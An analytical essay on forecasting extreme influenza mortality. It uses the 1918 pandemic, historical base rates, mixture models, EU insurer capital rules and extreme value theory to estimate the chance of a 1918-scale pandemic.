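
Taubenberger and Morens (2006), in *1918 Influenza*, describe three waves within about a year. The first began in March 1918, the second spread around the world from September to November, and many countries had a third in early 1919. The second wave struck both hemispheres at the same time, so the usual effect of winter cannot explain it. They also note that new pandemics have appeared at any time of year since the sixteenth century. They argue that a virus can spread even in weather that would normally hold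 it back when hardly anyone is immune. The ordinary seasonal pattern depends partly on immunity left by earlier seasons, so a record of ordinary seasons cannot show what happens when that immunity is missing.

### The wrong victims

Influenza normally kills mostly the very young and the very old, so a graph of its death rates by age is U-shaped. In 1918 the graph was W-shaped, with a third peak among young adults. The table compares death rates per 100,000 in 1918 with the range of the previous 18 years, using data from *Death Rates from Selected Causes, by 10-Year Groups, Race, and Sex*.

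| Age | Lowest and highest rates, 1900–1917 | Rate in 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,409 to 1,682 | 2,273 |
| 1–4 | 206 to 387 | 718 |
| 5–14 | 20 to 38 | 176 |
| 15–24 | 26 to 49 | 581 |
| 25–34 | 39 to 77 | 993 |
| 35–44 | 68 to 117 | 555 |
| 45–54 | 110 to 175 | 348 |
| 55–64 | 212 to 333 | 382 |
| 65–74 | 460 to 725 | 646 |
| 75–84 | 1,049 to 1,747 | 1,179 |
| 85 and over | 1,916 to 3,699 | 2,231 |

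In 1918, the death rate from influenza and pneumonia in every age group under 65 was higher than in any earlier year on record, while the rate in every group over 65 stayed within its usual range. At ages 25 to 34, the rate was almost 13 times the previous record. People aged 75 to 84 were 25 times as likely to die of influenza or pneumonia as people aged 25 to 34 in 1917, but only 1.2 times as likely in 1918. A life insurer with mostly young customers would have lost far more than the overall death rate suggests.

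One possible explanation is that older people had been exposed to a similar virus before 1889 and still had some immunity. Taubenberger and Morens cite figures that support this, showing that people over 65 made up 6% of influenza cases from 1900 to 1917 but only 0.6% in 1918. But they also point out that the earlier virus would have had to vanish without trace before 1889 and return about 30 years later. Even if the explanation is right, nobody could have used it in 1917, because scientists did not isolate a human influenza virus until the 1930s.

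### Differences between countries and the global death toll

Even a forecaster who knew that a terrible pandemic was coming would have struggled to predict how many people would die in a particular country. For *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues took places with good death records and compared death rates in the pandemic years with those before and after. According to NEJM Clinician, they had enough data for 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces. In the countries, the pandemic killed an average of 1.06% of the population. But HealthDay's *New flu pandemic could kill 62 million people* reports that the toll varied more than thirtyfold and was highest in poorer countries.

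This variation is one reason estimates of the global toll range from 20 million to 100 million. An early count by the bacteriologist Edwin Jordan gave 21,642,283 deaths, which is far more precise than the records could support. Nearly three-quarters of those deaths were in Asia, where many countries had poor records or none. In *The influenza of 1918*, Humphreys (2018) also attributes the uncertainty to weak surveillance in the developing world, and puts recent estimates at 50 million or more.

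Where death records are missing, researchers have to borrow death rates from elsewhere, and the estimated toll depends heavily on which rate they choose. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, a rate of 0.2% would mean 200,000 deaths, while a rate of 6% would mean 6 million, thirty times as many.

Taubenberger and Morens put the number of people who fell ill at about 500 million, a third of the world's population. A toll of 20 million would mean that 4% of them died, and a toll of 100 million would mean 20%. Both rates are consistent with their statement that more than 2.5% of patients died, so the number of cases does not narrow the estimated death toll much.

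### Whether base-rate reasoning failed

The forecaster of 1917 used official records, an obvious reference class and a standard formula, and still gave the actual outcome in 1918 almost no chance. That failure can seem to discredit forecasting from base rates.

A defender of base rates can reply that the reference class was too short. The national record began in 1900, so it just missed the pandemic that had started in 1889. Massachusetts had monthly figures going back to 1887, and they show three waves of that pandemic:

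| Wave | Peak month | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1890 | January 1890 | 34.8 |
| Spring 1891 | May 1891 | 23.9 |
| Winter 1891–92 | January 1892 | 98.5 |

Including these waves makes the forecast much less overconfident. The 15 epidemics up to 1917 caused a median of 23.9 excess deaths per 100,000. On a log scale, the 1918–19 epidemic is 5.5 standard deviations above their mean, and the estimated chance of an epidemic at least that large is about 1 in 18,000. That is roughly 10,000 times the chance estimated from the yearly rates on a log scale, although the first is per epidemic and the second per year. But epidemics came about every two years, so even this longer record implies one as bad as 1918–19 only about once in 35,000 years.

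(The calculation is also kinder to the forecaster than it should be. Public health statisticians worked out these excess deaths decades later, and they had to combine figures from one state with figures from large cities.)

A forecaster in 1917 who knew the older history could still reasonably have said that another major influenza epidemic would come eventually. The U.S. Public Health Service mentions a study by E. Symes Thompson that covers about 20 major epidemics in Great Britain between 1510 and 1890, or about one every 19 years. The Institute of Medicine's *The Story of Influenza* (2005) similarly says that scientists of the early twentieth century knew enough to anticipate the return of influenza.

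Nothing in these records suggested a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918–19. More than 2.5% of patients died, compared with less than 0.1% in other influenza pandemics, according to Taubenberger and Morens. The worst earlier wave in the Massachusetts record, in 1891–92, had less than a fifth of the excess deaths of 1918–19.

Base-rate reasoning therefore worked reasonably well for predicting whether a pandemic would come, but badly for predicting how many people it would kill. Most of the error came from assuming a bell curve, which made rates not seen in 18 years look practically impossible. A forecaster who admitted knowing nothing about the chance of rates above 206 would have been less precise but much closer to the truth.

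### What the spring wave could have shown by August 1918

The size of the first wave gave little warning. In the 35 large cities it peaked in April and caused 21.1 excess deaths per 100,000, slightly fewer than the epidemic of 1915–16. The April peak was not unusual either, since Massachusetts had April peaks in 1893 and 1915. In March an outbreak at Camp Funston, an army base in Kansas, made many soldiers ill but killed few. The first wave was also relatively mild in India, where it subsided by August, according to *A geographic analysis of population density thresholds in the influenza pandemic*.

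The ages of the dead were a better clue. In 2005 Donald Olson of Columbia University and colleagues published monthly death rates by age for New York City from 1911 to 1921, which showed an unusual spike among young adults between February and April 1918 (Science News, *Deaths in early 1918 heralded flu pandemic*). *The origins of the great pandemic* adds that influenza deaths in the city were higher in early 1918 than at any other time except that autumn. Yang, Petkova and Shaman later found, in *The 1918 influenza pandemic in New York City* (2013), that deaths rose most, relative to their normal level, among teenagers in the first wave and among people aged 25 to 29 in the later ones.

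This pattern also appeared outside New York. Hoffman (2011), in *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923*, found from death certificates that deaths from influenza and pneumonia shifted towards young adults in February 1918. The same change in two cities so far apart is unlikely to be a coincidence.

New York had recorded the deaths by August 1918, so in principle someone could have compared them with those of 1911 to 1917. Interpreting the comparison would have been harder. Hoffman calls a shift towards young adults typical of pandemic viruses, but an observer in 1918 did not know that a virus caused influenza and had no earlier example of a W-shaped curve.

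The war offered a more ordinary explanation. Across the registration states, the death rate from influenza and pneumonia at ages 25 to 34 had already risen from 51.4 in 1916 to 59.3 in 1917. The rate rose from 59.7 to 79.1 among men but fell from 42.6 to 38.6 among women. The United States had entered the war in April 1917, and the figures include military deaths, so crowded army camps are a likely cause of the rise among men. An observer in spring 1918 could easily have blamed the camps again. Separate figures for women would have helped test that explanation.

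Reasoning about immunity could have made the forecast worse, because immunity from the spring wave should have made a much larger wave within months unlikely. Taubenberger and Morens find it hard to explain why the larger wave came anyway. *Spatial dynamics of the 1918 influenza pandemic* cites growing evidence that the spring wave gave populations some protection in the autumn. If so, an observer who correctly expected protection would still have badly underestimated the number of deaths.

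The pandemic of 1889–92 was a better guide, because its first wave was not its worst. Taubenberger and Morens say the 1891 wave caused the most deaths, while in Massachusetts the wave of 1891–92 did. Anyone who suspected in August 1918 that a new pandemic had begun therefore had reason to expect a worse wave and to worry about young adults in particular. That would have been a much better forecast than the one from 1917. But the earlier pandemic took more than a year to return after its first wave, so they would have had little reason to expect the next wave within weeks. A forecast based on the 98.5 excess deaths of 1891–92 would also have been too low by a factor of 5.6.

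Olson doubts that recognising the early wave could have averted the catastrophe at the time, but argues that a similar warning today could give manufacturers six or seven months to produce and distribute a vaccine.

### Seasonal forecasts that still worked

Some forecasts from earlier winters would have been accurate even in 1918. Death rates among people over 65 were within their usual range, and the rate at ages 75 to 84 was 22% lower than in 1917. Influenza also came in winter as usual, with smaller peaks in December 1918 and January 1919, after the deadliest period had passed.

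The usual timing returned with the next large epidemic, which peaked on 11 February 1920 and caused 99.3 excess deaths per 100,000, about the same as the 1891–92 wave in Massachusetts. The U.S. Public Health Service dates the peaks of 38 epidemics between 1890 and 1953, and only the October 1918 peak falls outside December to May. A forecaster who had abandoned the seasonal pattern because of 1918 would have made worse forecasts for decades.

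The usual age pattern took a little longer to return. At ages 25 to 34, the death rate from influenza and pneumonia was 235.9 in 1919 and 180.6 in 1920, still far above normal. In 1921 it fell to 32.7, lower than in any year from 1900 to 1917.

The overall death rate from influenza and pneumonia averaged 125.5 per 100,000 from 1921 to 1930. The trend line from 1900 to 1917, which missed 1918 badly, gives 117 for that decade, only 7% too low. The close match was partly luck, because the rate had been rising for three years when the line ended. The plain average of the same 18 years, 162, was 29% too high, and adding 1918 would have raised it to 184, or 47% too high.

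## Putting a probability on an extreme season

A forecaster who fits a bell curve to ordinary years will give an epidemic like that of 1918 almost no chance. Counting past pandemics gives a more sensible figure. *H5N1*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about bird flu, lists influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. Five in about a century is a base rate of 5% a year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in the next ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

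### What to count

Five pandemics in a century are too few to estimate the annual rate precisely. If pandemics arrive at random, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 1.6% to 11.7%, so the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years could be anywhere from 15% to 69%.

The count also depends on which outbreaks qualify. Alexander notes that the 1977 virus may have escaped from a laboratory and did not kill many people, and Campolieti (2021), in *Tail risks and infectious disease*, lists 1977 as a notable epidemic year instead of a pandemic. A hospital manager would want to include COVID-19, because it fills beds as influenza does. Starting the count in 1918 also raises the rate, because the period then opens with a pandemic.

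The statistician Jacob Steinhardt used a much broader reference class in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Fifty-one events since 1500 have killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and 11 have killed at least 1% within a decade.

| What counts | Events | Period | Rate per year |
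|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemics on Alexander's list | 5 | About a century | 5% |
| The same, without 1918 and 1977 | 3 | 1919–2026 | 2.8% |
| Influenza pandemics with at least a million deaths | 2 | 1919–2026 | 1.9% |
| The same, plus COVID-19 | 3 | 1919–2026 | 2.8% |
| Any disaster that killed 0.1% of humanity | 51 | Since 1500 | About 10% |
| Any disaster that killed 1% within a decade | 11 | Since 1500 | 2% |

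The last two rows are a poor guide to influenza because most of the disasters were wars and famines. Only 15 of the 85 events in Steinhardt's full list, which goes back to antiquity, were epidemics. Steinhardt also suspects that many early disasters are missing. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer.

Multiplying yearly probabilities to get a ten-year figure also requires the years to be independent. Alexander asks whether pandemics are more like dice rolls, which don't depend on earlier rolls, or buses, which become more likely to arrive the longer you wait. The gaps between the five pandemics are 39, 11, 9 and 32 years, with an average of 23 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation would be near zero if pandemics followed a strict timetable, and about as large as the average if they arrived at random.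 Four gaps can't settle the question, so the 17 years since 2009 are a weak reason to think that a pandemic is due.

Base rates can also help when a virus looks dangerous. Before 2025, H5N1 bird flu had spread to cows and pigs. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance of at least 10,000 US human cases that year, while bettors on Manifold, a prediction market, gave 40%. Alexander preferred 5% and added 2.5% for other strains, to get a 7.5% chance of any influenza pandemic. An estimate this close to the base rate can be reasonable even for an alarming virus, because the base rate is an average over all past years, and in many of them some animal virus would have looked alarming if anyone had been watching. No H5N1 pandemic came in 2025. That outcome is only 1.6 times as likely if the chance was 5% as if it was 40%, so it is weak evidence for the lower forecast.

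### Combining ordinary seasons with pandemics

Most influenza pandemics have been far milder than the one in 1918. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers list six since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. Alexander counts one pandemic as bad as 1918 among the 25 or so of the past 500 years. If the chance of any pandemic is 5% a year, the chance of one as bad as 1918 is therefore 0.2% a year.

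A forecaster therefore needs two distributions, one for ordinary seasons and one for pandemics. If *p* is the chance of a pandemic, the chance that a season's deaths, X, will exceed some level *x* is:

P(X > x) = (1 − p) × P(X > x in an ordinary season) + p × P(X > x in a pandemic)

Let X be a season's influenza deaths as a multiple of those in a typical season. For ordinary seasons, X can follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is close to the spread of recent US hospital admission rates excluding 2021–22. For pandemics, one example is Alexander's odds for H5N1, which give a 30% chance that it would be about as bad as seasonal influenza, 63% that it would be 2 to 10 times as bad, 6% that it would be 10 to 100 times as bad, and less than 1% that it would be worse still.

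If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least twice the typical number of deaths is 0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 70%, or 7.5%. The table gives the results for other values of *p*, with Alexander's last category counted as 1% and the probability within each range spread evenly on a log scale.

| | p = 0 | p = 2.5% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median season | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Chance of at least twice the typical deaths | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
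| Chance of at least ten times the typical deaths | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 570 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 140 |
| Level exceeded one year in 200 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 22 |

A manager who only wants to know what next winter will probably be like can ignore *p*, the chance of a pandemic, since even a *p* of 10% raises the median by just 4%. But for someone planning for the worst year in 200, raising *p* from zero to 5% more than triples the level they have to prepare for, and raising it to 10% more than doubles that level again. With *p* at 5%, pandemics would cause about a quarter of all influenza deaths in the long run.

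These multiples are probably too low. Alexander's odds are only for the share of infected people who die, but a pandemic would also infect more people than an ordinary season because few would be immune. The odds are his own judgement about one virus, made after talking to experienced forecasters.

### What insurers have to set aside

EU law requires life insurers to plan for a one-in-200 year. An insurer's capital must cover the loss if death rates suddenly rise by 0.15 percentage points over the next 12 months, under the rule in *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA. For an insurer with 100,000 customers, that means 150 extra deaths. If each customer is insured for €100,000, the claims come to €15 million, before any reinsurance or money already set aside for those policies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269*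 changed many other capital requirements but still refers to this one.

The figure of 0.15 points comes from EIOPA's predecessor, CEIOPS. Its *L2 Final Advice on Standard Formula Life underwriting risk* (2009) relied on a 2007 model by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which estimated that a one-in-200-year pandemic would cause 1.0 to 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people in most developed countries. CEIOPS acknowledged that the model did not adequately allow for viruses jumping from birds to humans and left out other diseases, terrorism and earthquakes. Fixing these weaknesses would probably raise the estimate.

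An earlier draft had proposed 2.5 per 1,000. Comments published by CEIOPS (2009) include an objection from the Association of British Insurers that this was too high, and the final advice went back to 1.5. Officials said the lower figure was reasonable because another change to the rule stopped insurers from offsetting their losses with savings on annuities, the pensions that stop when a customer dies. They had good grounds for removing the offset, because a pandemic like that of 1918 kills many young customers while most pensioners survive.

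The US death rate from influenza and pneumonia rose by 424 per 100,000 in 1918, nearly three times the 150 in the EU rule. At ages 25 to 34 it rose by 934, more than six times the rule's figure. The rule could still be adequate, because insurers only have to survive a one-in-200 year, or a 0.5% chance. Alexander's odds imply a 0.35% yearly chance of an H5N1 pandemic at least as bad as 1918, which would be too rare for the rule to have to cover. But *Pandemic risk* cites an insurance-industry model that gives 0.5% to 1.0%. On those figures, the capital required by the rule would be too low unless modern medicine prevented most of the deaths.

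The annual chance of a pandemic, *p*, also affects how severe a pandemic a one-in-200 standard covers. The standard means being ready for all but the worst tenth of pandemics if *p* is 5%, and all but the worst fifth if *p* is 2.5%.

### Extreme value theory

Alexander chose his severity odds by judgement. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating them from data. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes, as Cirillo and Taleb (2020) mention in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. The forecaster sets a threshold, *u*, and fits a curve only to the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, those values roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

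P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, sets how far values typically go beyond the threshold. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly very large values become rare. If ξ is negative, X has a maximum. If ξ is zero, the chance of exceeding a level falls exponentially as the level rises. If ξ is positive, the distribution has a heavy tail, and far above the threshold an event ten times as large is 10^(1/ξ) times as rare. That is 100 times as rare when ξ is 0.5 and ten times as rare when ξ is 1.

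When ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. At exactly 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold step in size adds the same amount to the average, and the steps never end. The average of the observed data would keep jumping with each new record event, however many years of data there were. The disasters in Steinhardt's analysis that killed at least 1% of humanity roughly follow the pattern for ξ = 1. He estimates a 2% chance per year of a disaster killing 1%, and a 0.2% chance of one killing 10%.

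Choosing the threshold involves a compromise. If it is too low, ordinary values distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, there are too few values left to give a reliable estimate. (Campolieti's article describes these two effects the wrong way round.)

### US influenza since 1900

Campolieti applied the method to yearly US death rates from influenza and pneumonia from 1900 to 2018, which had a median of 32.3 per 100,000. He set the threshold at 140, which 23 of the 119 years exceeded, and estimated σ at 22.6 and ξ at 0.481. The standard 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.073 to 1.035, so the tail could be anything from one with a maximum to one with an infinite average. Another method, which allows an asymmetric interval, gives 0.107 to 1.318. This range is entirely above zero, which suggests a heavy tail.

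On these estimates, a rate of 233 per 100,000 is the level that the country should exceed once in 50 years, a chance of 2% a year. Campolieti gives the probability as about 0.10, but that is the chance in a year already known to be above 140. For the 1918 rate of 589.5, the formula gives:

(23/119) × [1 + 0.481 × (589.5 − 140)/22.6]^(−1/0.481) ≈ 0.0014

That is about once in 700 years. The log-scale bell curve fitted to 1900–1917 gave 1 in 200 million, although that comparison is unfair, because Campolieti's data include 1918 and the earlier forecast could not. The figure of 700 years is also very uncertain. If σ stays the same and ξ takes the lowest and highest values in the lopsided interval, the answer ranges from once in about 60 years to once in about 200,000. (The real range is probably somewhat narrower, because a higher ξ usually comes with a lower σ.)

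A more basic problem is that death rates fell for half a century. Sixteen of the 23 years above the threshold came before 1918, when a rate of 150 was ordinary. The formula treats all 119 years alike, so it implies a 19% chance that next year's rate will exceed 140, which is far too high today. Campolieti's second series partly avoids this problem because it counts only deaths attributed to influenza, which did not decline in the first half of the century. For that series ξ is 0.619, with a standard interval from 0.012 to 1.226, so the evidence for a heavy tail is a little stronger.

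A shorter data series avoids the long decline but contains no pandemic as severe as that of 1918. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* covers US pneumonia and influenza deaths from 1979 to 2011 and gives a 3% yearly chance of exceeding the highest rate in the data. The 1/(*n* + 1) rule for record highs also gives about 3% for 33 years of data, without any curve fitting. Extreme value theory can also estimate the size of a new record, but here the estimate is based on only those 33 years, with no such pandemic among them.

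### Epidemics over 2,500 years

Cirillo and Taleb went back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC to find more extreme events. They collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths, and together with the plague of Justinian and the influenza of 1918 it accounts for 74%.

Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, which implies an infinite average. That is impossible, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. To deal with this, they transformed each death toll, *Y*, before fitting the curve:

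Z = L − H × log[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Here L is the lower limit, and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. The formula hardly changes death tolls far below H, but it stretches those close to H towards infinity, so a curve without a maximum can fit them. Converting back gives a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the data. They therefore think the underlying risk is higher than the historical average suggests.

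The evidence for an infinite average before this adjustment is weak, because the standard error of ξ is 0.52, which puts the estimate of 1.62 only about 1.2 standard errors above 1. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could bring ξ below 1, but argue that averages would still be too erratic to trust. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) found that a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a log scale, fits the 72 epidemics about as well. The log-normal has a finite average and gives the very largest epidemics a lower probability. Cirillo and Taleb had also pointed out that the largest epidemic remains a big share of the total however many epidemics they include. Corral replied that this share can shrink very slowly even when the average is finite.

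The dispute over the two curves matters most for disasters larger than any on record, where there are no data to test either curve. Both curves support advising hospitals and insurers to distrust the historical average. Neither gives the probability of an epidemic in a given year, because the 72 epidemics show only how large an epidemic might be once one has happened.

### From epidemics to yearly probabilities

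Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated both the size and frequency of epidemics from a list of 395 that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population. The 1918 pandemic was among the most intense, at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. They estimated ξ at 1.40 and assumed that the distribution of intensity stays the same over the centuries while the number of epidemics per year changes.

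The published figures give an epidemic about a 0.35% chance of being at least as intense as the one in 1918. Around 1918 there were about three epidemics a year, so the yearly chance was 1.1%, or once in 91 years. From 2000 to 2019 there were about 0.7 a year, which lowers the chance to 0.25%, or once in 400 years. The published 95% interval for that last estimate is 332 to 489 years, but it covers only errors in the historical death tolls and greatly understates the full uncertainty.

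They also estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 would come once in 59 years. Their best-known result, a 38% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, is based on a much higher death toll. It assumes that a lifetime lasts 100 years and that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, which would make it a once-in-209-years event.

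All these probabilities are probably too high. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and according to the website Likelier, a coding error had roughly doubled them. Likelier gives a corrected chance of about 0.75% to 1% a year for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. If the error affected the other results equally, the lifetime chance falls from 38% to about 21%, and a pandemic like that of 1918 would be expected once in 800 years.

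Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues give a newer, higher estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They put the chance of a pandemic with as many deaths as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year. They simulated many possible outbreaks, taking account of how often animal viruses infect people, how people travel and how well governments respond. Unlike a short historical record, simulations can include events that have never happened, but their results depend on the modellers' assumptions about each step.

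Their simulations also give an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. The Center for Global Development points out that a typical year would have far fewer, because rare disasters raise the average. A health ministry could use the 2.5 million figure to decide how much to spend on prevention over several decades, but it would almost certainly be wrong as a forecast for next year.

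The estimates for a pandemic on the scale of 1918 are closer together than one might expect.

| Basis | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| One such influenza pandemic in 500 years | 0.2% |
| Alexander's odds for H5N1 alone | 0.35% |
| Insurance industry model | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| US death rates, 1900–2018 | 0.14% |
| Epidemics worldwide since 1600 | 0.25%, or about half that if corrected |

The highest estimate is only about eight times the lowest, but this agreement is less reassuring than it seems because most of the estimates depend heavily on 1918 and so are not independent.

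### How much one pandemic can prove

If the only evidence were one such pandemic in 500 years, the 95% interval for the yearly chance would run from 0.005% to 1.1%, or from once in 20,000 years to once in 90. No statistical method can narrow that range much without assuming a relationship between smaller and larger epidemics. Extreme value theory assumes one when it uses the sizes of moderately bad events to estimate the chance of terrible ones. This is reasonable if the same process produces both, but doubtful for the US death rates, where most of the years above the threshold were ordinary winters in a less healthy country.

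Old death tolls are another weakness. Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed each toll in their data by up to 20%, repeated this 10,000 times, and always found ξ above 1. They also dropped up to seven epidemics at random, with similar results. But 20% is a small error for such records, as the wide range of estimates for 1918 shows. Marani and colleagues allowed errors of up to 50%, and ξ still changed little, because the tolls range from thousands to over 100 million and halving one barely changes the overall pattern.

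Missing death tolls are a more serious problem than inaccurate ones, because they are not missing at random. Marani and colleagues had no death toll for 105 of their 395 epidemics and assumed, from historical accounts, that all of them were small. If a few were large, then large epidemics are more common than estimated. A death toll recorded before an epidemic ends can also be misleading. Cirillo and Taleb's list, compiled in April 2020, gives COVID-19 about 133,500 deaths, which puts it below their threshold. By the middle of 2021 it had killed more than 3.5 million people.

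### Whether 1918 could happen again

The old record may exaggerate today's risk because medicine has changed so much. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and drugs had begun to affect how they ended, so their estimates of intensity apply to a world without modern treatment. Alexander thinks a virus as severe as that of 1918 would probably kill fewer people now, because medicine is better and there is no world war.

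Other changes increase the risk. In 2003, according to Madhav and colleagues, one person with SARS at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom then took international flights. Within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Madhav and colleagues also cite evidence that animal viruses are causing human epidemics increasingly often. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic would also roughly triple.

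There is no reason to expect better medicine and faster spread to cancel out exactly, but a forecaster can account for them separately in the mixture formula. More frequent outbreaks raise *p*, while better treatment lowers the number of deaths in a pandemic. If an insurer doubled *p* from 5% to 10% in the earlier example, the one-in-200 level would rise from 9.3 to 22. Halving the deaths as well would lower it to about 11, which is still above the original 9.3.

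The 1918 virus is unlikely to cause the same disaster again, because H1N1 viruses still circulate every winter and most people have some immunity to them. But a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of a similar death toll from any virus. Some scientists worry about H5N1 because, like the 1918 virus, it can provoke a dangerous overreaction of the immune system. Alexander notes that H5N1 may do this only because it has not yet adapted to humans, and that a version that spread easily between people might be milder. But the 1918 virus became deadlier after it had begun to spread, so such a version of H5N1 might not be milder.

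### Exact odds for events nobody has seen

A forecaster has no count of disasters worse than any on record, so any probability for them has to come from an assumption. The historian Byron Wall gives an early example in *Pinning Down Outliers*. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that a unanimous jury of *n* members has a chance of (½)ⁿ⁺¹ of being wrong, or 1 in 8,192 for twelve jurors. He assumed that, without evidence to the contrary, all possibilities are equally likely, and did not use a record of mistaken verdicts.

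British critics such as Robert Leslie Ellis and John Venn objected that only a long series of similar cases can justify a probability. Wall suspects that statisticians nevertheless began to accept exact odds for very rare events between 1897, when Venn stopped working on probability, and about 1933, but he was still looking for texts to support this. His example of the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet is easier to document. Quetelet treated the average person as nature's ideal and unusual people as nature's mistakes, so he had little interest in extremes. Cirillo and Taleb, by contrast, consider extremes the most informative part of the record.

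The criticism clearly applies to the bell curves fitted to 1900–1917. It applies less to the estimates of 0.1% to 1% a year, which are based on at least one real pandemic of that size. Alexander's estimate for an H5N1 pandemic more than 100 times as bad as seasonal influenza has no such basis. He calls such a pandemic unprecedented and puts its probability at less than 1%. By giving only an upper limit, he claims less knowledge than he would with an exact figure.
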